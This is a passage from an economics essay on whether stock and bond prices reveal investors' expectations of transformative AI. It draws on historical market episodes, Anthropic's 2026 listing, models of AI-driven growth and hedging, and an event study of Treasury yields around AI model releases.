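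Alchian remembered the price reaching about $13 in the December before the test, but it did not get there until three weeks after the test. The rise in late 1953 was much smaller. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, found that this gain was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a brief dip, when compared with the shares' average return from January to July 1953. When Struby added data from after the test to the comparison period, the gain was generally insignificant until the end of March 1954. The company also announced on 30 November that its profit for the first nine months of 1953 had risen from about $16,000 to $113,000, so investors may simply have been anticipating good results.

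Insiders could still have contributed to the rise. The Atomic Energy Commission had decided in 1951 to produce lithium for a possible bomb, and Newhard notes that insider trading was still legal. The rise is weak evidence that investors priced in a secret a few months early, partly because a random pick from the four metals would have been right a quarter of the time.

### The Challenger disaster

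The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines trading that day in the shares of the four main shuttle contractors. So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it 13 minutes after the explosion. Its shares ended the day down 11.9%, while those of Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell between 2% and 3.3%. Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the boosters' seals lost their resilience in the cold. In June, a presidential commission named the seals as the cause.

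Morton Thiokol's shares may have fallen further than the others only because the company depended more on the shuttle. James Surowiecki accepted that this might explain part of the gap, but noted that the company also made airbags, salt and chemicals (in the comments on *Crowds and market caps*, a 2005 Crooked Timber blog post). NASA provided 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the other three. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this difference would justify a fall of about 4.5%, and they attribute the rest to blame for the accident. The company lost $200 million in market value, close to their estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it.

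Investors quickly identified Morton Thiokol as the company responsible for the Challenger accident, but they had not foreseen it. The company's shares did not fall beforehand, even though it had asked outside experts for help with the seals three months earlier and its engineers had advised against that morning's launch.

Even perfectly informed investors might not have moved the price noticeably. If they had seen a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company 12% of its value, the shares should have been 0.6% cheaper, about a third of their typical daily movement. Stable prices before a rare disaster are therefore poor evidence that investors overlooked the risk.

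### Two world wars

The First World War is a better comparison for AI because it affected government bonds everywhere. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, tracks the yield on consols, British government bonds with no fixed repayment date. The yield was 3.33% on 26 June 1914, two days before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and 3.29% on 17 July. It did not reach 3.55% until 31 July, when the London Stock Exchange closed for five months. Consols lost 9.3% of their value by the end of the year, and by 1920 holders of British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation.

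The yield on Austrian bonds rose slightly earlier, from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week before 17 July. Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia a few days later.

Investors in 1914 knew that a great war would raise interest rates, but they did not expect one. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes *The Economist* arguing that such a war would force governments to borrow heavily and so push rates up. The published version, Ferguson (2006), finds that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the previous four decades. Repeated crises that ended peacefully may have made investors complacent. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* considers a more rational explanation for the low yields on riskier governments' bonds, that creditors had become better protected.

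The July figures rule out a widespread belief that war was likely, but they do not show that investors ignored the possibility. If investors had seen a 10% chance of a war that would cut the price of consols by 9.3%, the yield should have risen by only 0.03 percentage points, less than it had moved in one week in June.

Before the Second World War, investors reacted much sooner. German bonds began falling in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds followed in 1935. Shares in the arms manufacturer Vickers rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. By early 1938 money was leaving London for the United States. Ferguson estimates that investors, remembering what had happened after 1914, priced in the war at least one year ahead and perhaps as many as three. The Depression and government defaults also lowered bond prices in the 1930s.

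Investors who foresaw the war still misjudged its effect on prices. Based on the previous war, they preferred American shares to British ones, but British shares did better over the following decade. The British government also controlled the capital market tightly enough that long-term interest rates fell during the war. Investors who foresaw transformative AI could make a similar mistake if governments responded by holding down bond yields.

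### Covid-19 and the 2020 election

American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, then fell by about a third in five weeks. In the comments on the essay by Chow and colleagues, readers disagreed about whether investors had been slow to react. One had published a warning on 6 February and was already stocking up at home. Another recalled a forecasting tournament in mid-January in which only one participant thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. A third pointed out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases.

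Share prices therefore fell as evidence of international spread arrived. This is a reasonable defence of investors, but it does not show that they anticipated the spread. If a pandemic would cut share prices by a third, a 30% chance of one should already have cut them by about 10%. Bond investors may have reacted sooner, since the ten-year Treasury yield fell by more than a third of a percentage point in January, though they had other worries too.

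The US presidential election later that year is a clearer example of mispricing. For weeks after Joe Biden won, betting markets offered generous odds on bets that Donald Trump would not overturn the result. For instance, a contract bought for 90 cents that paid $1 if the result stood would earn 11% in about two months. Some well-informed traders made hundreds of thousands of dollars this way, but they did not have enough money to outweigh the people betting on Trump.

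These markets were tiny compared with the market for government debt, and some capped how much each person could bet. Cryptocurrency markets without caps had the same mispricing, although large investors probably stayed away because it was hard to move money into them quickly. The episode shows that prices can stay wrong when informed traders have too little capital, even if the facts are public and the bet will soon pay off.

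### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was closer to the danger that people fear from AI. President Kennedy announced on the evening of 22 October that the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba, and the crisis eased on 28 October. Ferguson found that share, currency and commodity prices hardly moved between those dates. By contrast, the Dow Jones index fell about 4.5% overnight, from 224 to 214, when the Korean War began in 1950.

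The public did not know that American nuclear forces were on their highest alert short of war, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. Government controls also made it hard to move money into gold or foreign currencies. Ferguson prefers the simpler explanation that nobody could calculate the financial effects of an all-out nuclear war or usefully prepare a portfolio for one.

The markets' calm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also fits the theory that fear of extinction makes people spend more instead of switching assets, because people had only a few days in which to spend more. They would have much longer if a danger from AI lasted for decades, so the calm in 1962 is weak evidence that bond yields would stay unchanged in that case.

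Investors did react somewhat to the crisis. Chow and colleagues mention a study in which the shares of companies based in likely Soviet target cities did worse than others. A company's location would not matter if everyone were going to die, so the investors who sold these shares were probably imagining a war that some cities and the stock market would survive. Comparing companies this way can show that investors feared a limited disaster, but it can't show whether they also feared extinction.

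### Which cases resemble AI

| Case | Did insiders know beforehand? | Could investors protect themselves or profit? | Was there a recent precedent? | How soon would a bet pay off? | When did prices move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Yes | Yes | No | Months | Perhaps months early |
| Challenger | Some engineers feared it | Yes | No | Hours | Within minutes of the accident |
| First World War | A few officials, shortly before | Yes | No | Weeks | In the final week |
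| Second World War | Hitler's moves were public | Yes | Yes | Years | One to three years early |
| Covid-19 | Warnings were public | Yes | Only smaller outbreaks | Weeks | As the virus spread abroad |
| 2020 election | The result was public | Yes | Yes | About two months | Odds stayed wrong for weeks |
| Missile crisis | A few officials knew more | Not against all-out war | No | Days | Hardly at all |

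Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember them because they are striking. They remember Alchian's story because he was right and July 1914 because investors were wrong. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before 1914 barely moved London bond prices, and no general war followed. An investor who sold bonds in every crisis would have been wrong repeatedly before being right in 1914. A fair test would start with a list of predicted upheavals, including those that never happened.

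With that caution, recent experience seems to have helped investors most. Ferguson tentatively suggests that investors stop learning from a world war about twenty-five years after it. Transformative AI has no precedent in living memory, so in this respect it resembles the First World War. As with Covid-19, anyone can read the warnings about it.

AI companies and their suppliers see new models and large orders before the public does, much as some people knew that the government wanted lithium. But their knowledge is less definite than the Atomic Energy Commission's knowledge of what it planned to put in its bomb, because people who build AI disagree about when it will become transformative and what will happen then.

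Investors could profit from an AI boom, much as they could from the rise in demand for lithium, but they would not live to collect any profit from a sudden AI catastrophe, which would be more like all-out nuclear war in 1962.

The biggest difference between these events and transformative AI is that a bet on AI could take decades to pay off, which gives traders little reason to correct a mistaken price. In the clearest example of early pricing, the Second World War, investors reacted one to three years ahead, or about six if the fall in German bonds in 1933 counts. These cases give some reason to expect yields to rise in the last few years before transformative AI, but none of them tests whether investors can price an event twenty or thirty years away.

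## What stock prices can and cannot reveal

A high price for AI shares could reflect hope of a boom, ordinary commercial success or even fear of AI. Anthropic was worth about $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026, two weeks after it first sold shares to the public, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That valuation, alongside a real interest rate of under 3%, does not necessarily mean that shareholders expect an AI revolution and bondholders do not, because many investors own both shares and bonds.

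### How faster growth affects a share's value

A share is worth the profits its owner will receive, discounted for the wait and the risk. If a company will pay D in dividends next year, and its dividends then grow at the rate g for ever, the share price is

P = D ÷ (r + k − g)

where r is the safe real interest rate and k is the extra return investors want for taking risk. With r at 3%, k at 4% and g at 2%, a share that pays $1 next year is worth $20. If this one company's growth rose to 4%, the price would rise to $33.

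When the whole economy grows faster, the interest rate rises too. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, the Ramsey rule turns the formula into

P = D ÷ (ρ + k + (γ − 1)g)

The table shows the price of a share as a multiple of next year's dividend, with a time preference of 1% and a risk premium of 4%.

| Growth expected for ever | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 20 | 14 |
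| 5% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 8% | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 30% | No finite price | 20 | 3 |

When γ is 1, the higher interest rate exactly cancels the benefit of faster growth, so share prices would be the same whether investors expected growth of 2% or 30%. When γ is 2, expectations of a boom lower share prices. If expected growth rose from 2% to 5%, profits would have to jump by about 43% at the outset to keep share prices from falling, which could happen if AI moved income from workers to shareholders. When γ is 0.5, dividends eventually grow faster than investors discount them, and shares have no finite price.

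Economists disagree about which column is realistic. Chow and colleagues note that papers on the wider economy often use values of γ above 1, while papers on asset prices typically use values below 1. Growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of substitution (the inverse of γ) is below 1, as in their own example, although their text mistakenly says above 1. A study of mortgage borrowers estimated an elasticity of 0.1, equivalent to a γ of 10, which would make share prices fall sharply on news of faster growth.

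A yearly chance of extinction, h, adds to the discount rate in the same way as time preference. In the column where γ is 1, a 1% yearly chance reduces the price from 20 times dividends to about 17. Higher expected growth can offset the effect of extinction risk on share prices. Suppose γ is 0.5, and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 4% but also come to expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The share price stays at 25 times dividends, but the safe real rate rises from 2% to 4%.

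### Profits that may go to someone else

Even if AI enriches humanity, today's shareholders may get little of the money. Chow and colleagues mention that OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, that other laboratories might agree to donate profits above some threshold, and that a government might nationalise a company whose technology became powerful enough. Many of the eventual winners may also not exist yet, a problem they illustrate with the example of buying shares in car makers at the start of the twentieth century. Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers, because two companies with equally good AI would have to keep cutting prices to win each other's business.

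The objection that an unlisted company might build the technology is weaker now. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first publicly traded company at the frontier of AI. OpenAI is still private. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its listing until the first half of 2027.

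Anthropic's stock price does not require an economic transformation either. The company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). At that pace, a value of $1.63 trillion is about 37 times yearly revenue. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and think that in ten years Anthropic will be a mature company worth 20 times its yearly profits. It would have to be worth $4.2 trillion by then and earn about $210 billion a year. With a 30% profit margin, it would need about $700 billion in yearly revenue, so its revenue would have to grow by 32% a year for a decade.

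That would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in the world, but its revenue would equal only about 2% of America's present GDP. Much of that revenue could be money that businesses now spend on other software or on workers. An investor could therefore pay the December price while expecting the economy to grow by 2% or 3% a year.

The price is also too unstable to measure anyone's long-term forecast precisely. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, a rise of 65% in eight days. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes the early losses mostly to worries about the return on AI spending and to a brief leadership crisis at Nvidia. It adds that two of Anthropic's founders had each sold more than $280 million of shares. Rules about who can or must trade may also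 affect the price. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that some 315 million shares held by employees and early investors became available for sale on the first day, which may have lowered the price. If the company joins the Nasdaq-100 index, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of AI.

### What AI companies' spending implies about growth

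Some economists think investors already expect very fast growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from corporate investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and about $1.09 trillion for 2027. Unless these companies are wasting their shareholders' money, they must think AI has become productive enough to justify the expense.

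The calculation assumes that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. Spending of $155 billion in 2022 was then just enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. In the model, companies want a stock of equipment proportional to its productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by x, they want x times as much equipment. They first replace a quarter of the old stock and build up to the new level, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total investment from 2024 to 2027, about $2.45 trillion, is 3.95 times the original stock, so

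0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x = 3.95

and x is about 2.7. The companies are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen by 170%.

Wachter and Wachter then consider whether more jumps of this size will follow by 2030, assuming a 50% chance in each of two years.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
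| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

By comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years. Much of this very large gap comes from the 50% probability, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents maximum uncertainty. Investment data support only the first jump.

Even that jump may not happen if the companies have judged badly, as telephone companies did when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. A race for a single prize can also make total investment excessive, since each company may spend as though it will win. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation separately for each company, the implied productivity gain ranges from a doubling for Amazon to a sixfold increase for Oracle. Windfall Trust considers the method a good measure of what AI firms believe,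 which may differ from what the buyers of their shares and bonds believe.

The paper uses share prices when it considers growth after 2030. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid dividends of 1.06% of their market value. Adding an assumed risk premium of 5% to a thirty-year real yield of 2.7% gives a required return of nearly 8% a year. Subtracting the dividend yield leaves about 7% a year that shareholders must expect to come from growth. In the model, this growth rate corresponds to a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump.

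That inference depends heavily on its assumptions. With a risk premium of 3%, the same calculation gives growth of only 4.6%. Companies also return cash by buying back shares. If they spent another 1.5% of their market value on buybacks each year, the growth needed in total payouts would be about 1.5 percentage points lower than the growth needed in dividends alone.

The paper's most important result for this debate is that safe interest rates might barely react to such expectations. In the version where the AI sector has grown to dominate the economy, the jumps add about 3.7 percentage points a year to average consumption growth. If that growth were steady and certain, the safe rate would rise by the same amount. But the jumps are rare and unpredictable, and people in the model strongly dislike risk, so the safe rate rises by only half a point. The extra return that investors want on shares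 rises by about three points. If the model's risk aversion were lower, at 1 instead of 3, the safe rate would rise by about two points.

Real yields near 3% are therefore compatible with a belief in occasional large AI booms, but much harder to reconcile with a belief that growth will soon reach 30%. Even the scenario with two further jumps, which Wachter and Wachter call the singularity, adds an average of only 8.3 percentage points to annual growth up to 2030.

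### AI shares as insurance against AI

People might also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI has good reason to own part of the company that makes it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden advance that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it. Their consumption therefore falls by 25%, while the owners of private AI companies become much richer.

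AI companies' dividends more than triple in that event, going from 15% of all dividends to 32% of a larger total, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. Chen sets γ at 4, which makes a dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. AI shares thus pay the most when households most need money, so households will pay a high price for them.

| Yearly chance of the event | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares |
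|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Fear of lost income accounts for most of the difference. If the same event left households' consumption unchanged, AI shares in the model would trade at about 12 times dividends and other shares at just under 10. Fear of extinction has the opposite effect, because the shares would never pay out.

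The premium depends on households being unable to buy enough of the companies that will gain. Founders and early investors hold much of the valuable stock, and some of the future winners do not exist yet. If households could invest in all the winners, they would share in the gains and have little left to insure against. By this reasoning, Anthropic's listing should have lowered the prices of older AI shares by giving worried investors another way to protect themselves. Those prices did fall in November, but The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the fall to AI companies financing one another's purchases, Nvidia's leadership crisis, and the Democrats' strong results in the midterm elections.

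Interest rates offer a better test. By Barro's formula for disasters that people survive, a 1% annual chance of the event in Chen's model would lower the safe real rate by about 2.2 percentage points. High AI share prices would therefore suggest fear if real rates were falling, but would fit hope better if they were rising. Real rates have risen since 2022, which counts against fear as the main reason for high AI share prices, although the cause of the rise is disputed.

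AI agents wrote Chen's paper, apart from the preface and most of one appendix. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, warns in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would try to block AI development, is wrong as stated, but the share prices in the table do not depend on it. A more serious weakness is that the model assumes AI shares would do well while ordinary households became poorer. Many companies sell to those households, and in February 2026 investors had a reason to consider what would happen if these companies' customers lost their incomes.

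### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, as summarised in Bianet's *Citrini’nin 2028 senaryosu*, AI improves faster than expected, profits and productivity soar, and companies dismiss office workers. Those workers spend less, so companies under pressure automate more jobs, and nothing stops the cycle. The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. Unemployment in the scenario exceeds 10% and the stock market falls by 38%, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026).

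Share prices fell on the Monday after publication, and the Dow Jones index lost about 800 points. TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu* reports that IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, and that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell more than 9%. The delivery company DoorDash, the essay's example of a middleman that AI assistants could undercut, lost 6.6%. Visa, Mastercard and American Express also fell.

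The essay contained no new data and was presented as a scenario, not a forecast. A White House economist called it "science fiction". If investors already knew everything in it, an efficient market should not have reacted. But they may have learned something about one another. A trader who had privately worried about software companies could see millions of people reading the same argument and expect them to sell.

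The essay may also have received too much of the blame. TRT Haber mentions uncertainty about American trade policy as another cause of the fall. The analyst Pablo Piovano argues in FXStreet's *The Citrini report* that investors had crowded into AI shares at prices that assumed everything would go well, so any plausible bad story could make them sell. Software shares had also been falling for weeks. Kikar HaShabbat reported that a large software fund had lost about 24% since the start of the year and that hedge funds had made about $24 billion by betting against the industry.

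One day's trading is not enough to separate these causes, but the companies that fell furthest included several whose products or fees AI might replace. A general worry about trade policy would not obviously explain why Datadog and DoorDash fell so far. Investors seem to have taken the threat to particular businesses seriously, whether or not they believed in an economic collapse.

### Comparing one company with another

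Comparing companies makes share prices somewhat easier to interpret. A reader commenting on an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested measuring AI shares against other shares, since a higher interest rate lowers both. Another commenter thought chip makers were especially useful to watch, because most are publicly traded and private rivals would struggle to displace them. He had recommended them as a gauge less than a year earlier, and Nvidia's shares had since risen by about 161%.

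The comparison does not completely remove the effect of interest rates. Suppose investors discount all dividends at 7% a year, and expect dividends to grow 4% a year at an AI company and 2% at an ordinary one. The AI company's shares are then worth 33 times dividends and the ordinary company's 20 times. If the discount rate rises to 8%, those multiples fall to 25 and 17. The AI company loses 25% of its value and the ordinary company 17%, because more of the AI company's profits lie far in the future. News of an economy-wide boom could therefore reduce the premium on AI shares by raising interest rates, even if AI companies were about to succeed.

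We also cannot observe what Nvidia's price would be in a world without AI. When the company was worth $400 billion, a commenter pointed out that nobody could therefore tell how much of that value came from hopes of an AI boom.

Relative prices are more useful for questions about who will win. They can show which company investors prefer, which a government bond yield cannot. Exame reports that in their most recent quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion and Anthropic one of $567 million, and that some investors thought the two companies' values should be further apart. In September OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it had to lower its target. By the end of November its sales were nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

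Share prices can also show which dangers investors have in mind. CrowdStrike's shares were among those that fell most after the Citrini essay, when investors feared AI would replace software. They later surged on fears of AI-assisted hacking, though this may partly have been a recovery from the earlier losses. According to the Hindustan Times article that reported the surge, companies vulnerable to hackers should trade at a discount, and frequent targets include health care, finance, telecoms and transport. If shares in those industries fell while shares in security companies rose, investors would probably be expecting more cyberattacks.

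Comparing companies' share prices cannot reveal a fear of extinction, just as it could not during the Cuban missile crisis. If many investors shared that fear, all share prices might fall together, as they would after an ordinary rise in interest rates.

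## How bond yields moved when AI models were released

Nobody can observe what bond yields would be without AI, so the level of yields is hard to interpret. Changes over a few weeks are easier to study, because slow forces such as ageing populations hardly matter in that time. If investors think AI could transform the economy, news of its progress should move long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, tested this using the release dates of new AI models. They found that yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues would expect good news about AI to raise them.

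### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates, from OpenAI's ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to its GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four companies that most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard where people compare answers from rival systems. Andrews and Farboodi preferred releases to events such as earnings reports because a release gives investors more information about the technology and less about a company's finances.

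Some of that information gets out early, and investors may need time to understand the rest. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia, whose shares plunged a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that commentators blamed for the fall. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used two windows around each release. The shorter covers 15 trading days on each side, or about six weeks in all, and the longer covers 30 on each side.

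These windows often overlap. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, one trading day after xAI's Grok 4.1 and four after OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so a change in yields that day could belong to any of the three. Andrews and Farboodi borrowed a method from Björkegren to deal with this:

Δy_t = Σ α_j + ε_t

Here Δy_t is the change in a bond's yield on day t, and ε_t is the part unrelated to AI releases. The sum includes one α_j for each release whose window covers that day, where j is the number of trading days since the release. In the shorter window, the change on 18 November is therefore α₀ + α₁ + α₄ + ε_t. The regression estimates the α values that best fit the whole record, and adding them up across the window gives the total change around a typical release.

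The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. If ChatGPT moved yields more than GPT-5.1 did, the estimates will blend the two and be hard to interpret. The problem is worst in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 release dates. Every trading day that year fell within 30 trading days of a release, so the longer window leaves no ordinary days from 2025 for comparison.

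### Could the fall be chance?

Bond yields change every day for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to judge whether yields had fallen by more than chance would explain.

The permutation test repeats the calculation 5,000 times, using random dates in place of the real release dates but keeping the same number in each calendar year. If yields fell further around the real dates than around almost all the random sets, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

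This test assumes that companies were equally likely to release a model on any trading day of the year, which may be wrong because a company might rush out a model when a rival releases one. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the real release dates, including any clusters, and sliding the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. Each shift matches the releases with yields from the wrong time, which shows how large a change can arise by coincidence. The time-shift test assumes instead that yields behave in a statistically similar way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi dropped the eight releases after 7 July 2025, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

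### Yields fell most around good news

Treasury yields fell by a simple average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. A fall of that size raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. Yields on TIPS and corporate bonds also fell.

To separate releases that impressed from those that disappointed, Andrews and Farboodi used a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

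The table gives p-values for the change in yields by the end of each window. They are already corrected for multiple testing, since Andrews and Farboodi tested many maturities of both Treasuries and TIPS.

| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days | Permutation test, 30 days | Time-shift test, 15 days | Time-shift test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with forecasts moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
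| 13 with forecasts moving later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the fall in yields is significant at the 5% level only in the permutation test with the shorter window. The change in yields is significant in three of the four tests for the 17 encouraging releases and in none for the 13 disappointing ones.

The p-values in the table are not corrected for the choice between two windows. Andrews and Farboodi suggest correcting for this by doubling the smaller of the two p-values. This gives 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for the encouraging ones in the permutation test, and 0.16 and 0.06 in the time-shift test. So the evidence for encouraging releases is fairly strong if their dates were as good as random, and borderline otherwise.

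Finding a significant result for only one group does not prove that the groups differ, because the other group's 13 releases may be too few to reveal an effect. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ranked all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. In the shorter window, the correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, results very unlikely to be due to chance. In the longer window, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.22, and neither was significant.

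The S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares moved about as much around model releases as around random dates, apart from brief exceptions early in the window. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expected effect is small. If a share costs 20 times its yearly dividend, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate should raise its price by only about 2%, which is easy to miss among several weeks of normal price changes.

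### Leaks and other news

Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders see models early. For example, the evaluation group METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

Leaks can explain part of the early fall, but probably not all of it. Two or three weeks is a long time for traders to act on a secret, and the few people who test models before release don't manage bond funds. Björkegren mentions a betting market on GPT-5's release date, where the odds began to rise only four days beforehand, although rumours about how much better the model would be had circulated for months. The early fall could also be a coincidence, if unrelated news happened to arrive just before several releases.

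The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 is the most obvious other possible cause of the fall in yields, because it sent investors rushing into government bonds. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out four days later. When Andrews and Farboodi removed any single release date, including that one, the results barely changed. When they removed two or three, yields still fell around encouraging releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

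They also adjusted for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. In another check, they drew the random dates only from days with events that often move bonds, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and auctions of government debt. The fall in yields around encouraging releases remained significant for long-term bonds in both cases. It also appeared in each of three separate periods (up to the end of 2023, during 2024 and during 2025), although 2024 had only three encouraging releases.

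These checks make a single accident an unlikely explanation. They are less reassuring about 2025, when announcements about tariffs and other American policies repeatedly moved the bond market. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the paper, ended its sample at the close of 2024 for this reason. More than half of the dates in the current version are from 2025.

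### What the fall would mean in the simplest model

Andrews and Farboodi convert the fall in yields into a change in investors' beliefs using a model much like the Ramsey rule with an added hazard, h. In their version, h is the yearly chance of any event that makes money worthless, whether extinction or unlimited abundance. They apply the model to TIPS forward rates for 10 to 20 years ahead, when AI might have changed the economy. Around an average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with ordinary dates. If the whole fall came from h, investors cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If it all came from growth, and γ is 2, they cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by half as much, 0.049 points. The fall could also reflect a mixture of the two.

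Greater uncertainty about growth could also have lowered rates, but its effect compounds over time, so forward rates for later years should have fallen more. Andrews and Farboodi found that forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon, so they think uncertainty explains little of the decline.

The changes are small individually but large when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2% to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, investors in November 2022 would have had to believe that chance was at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% per decade. The thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of that year. Subtracting 2.93 points for extreme outcomes would leave about −1.3% for impatience and ordinary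 growth together, which is hard to believe.

Andrews and Farboodi also find these totals surprisingly large and call some of the model's assumptions implausible. Real yields rose over the three years as a whole, so other forces must have more than offset the effect of any such change in beliefs.

They then tested whether a lower chance of worthless money could be the only cause, by comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-linked one that pays on the same date. Suppose the ordinary bond costs 40 cents, the inflation-linked bond costs 60 cents, and investors see a 20% chance that money will be worthless by then. If that chance falls to 10%, the chance that the payments will be useful rises from 80% to 90%, so both prices rise by an eighth, to 45 and 67.5 cents. The ordinary bond still costs two-thirds as much as the other, so a change in the chance of extinction or boundless wealth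 does not change the ratio of the two prices.

In the data, the ratio of ordinary Treasury prices to TIPS prices rose at maturities of nine years or more, and the result was stronger for longer bonds. Something else must have changed too, and the natural candidate is a fall in expected long-run inflation. The test cannot show that investors' fear of extinction stayed the same, because that fear could have eased while expected inflation fell.

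### A gloomier reading in 2025

In the first version of the paper, in July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi suggested that new models might have made investors more pessimistic. They estimated the change in yearly growth or risk at 0.132 points per release, before dividing by γ for growth. In the September version, they said this figure came from the wrong sample and that the correct one for 2023 and 2024 was 0.208. Their current estimate is 0.098, less than half that, but they have also changed the bonds and the range of maturities they use.

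Both versions from 2025 covered 15 releases, including DeepSeek. The September version relied on the median change in yields, which a few extreme events cannot distort. The fall in yields over the 15-day window was significant at the 5% level for thirty-year Treasury bonds but not for ten-year ones (p = 0.15).

That version also contains a result that the 2026 paper does not revisit. Andrews and Farboodi expected yields to make bigger moves than usual around model releases, some up and some down, because a release should bring more news than an ordinary day. Instead, the moves were no bigger than usual but tended to be downward. This does not rule out a response to AI, since larger random movements could hide a small push in one direction.

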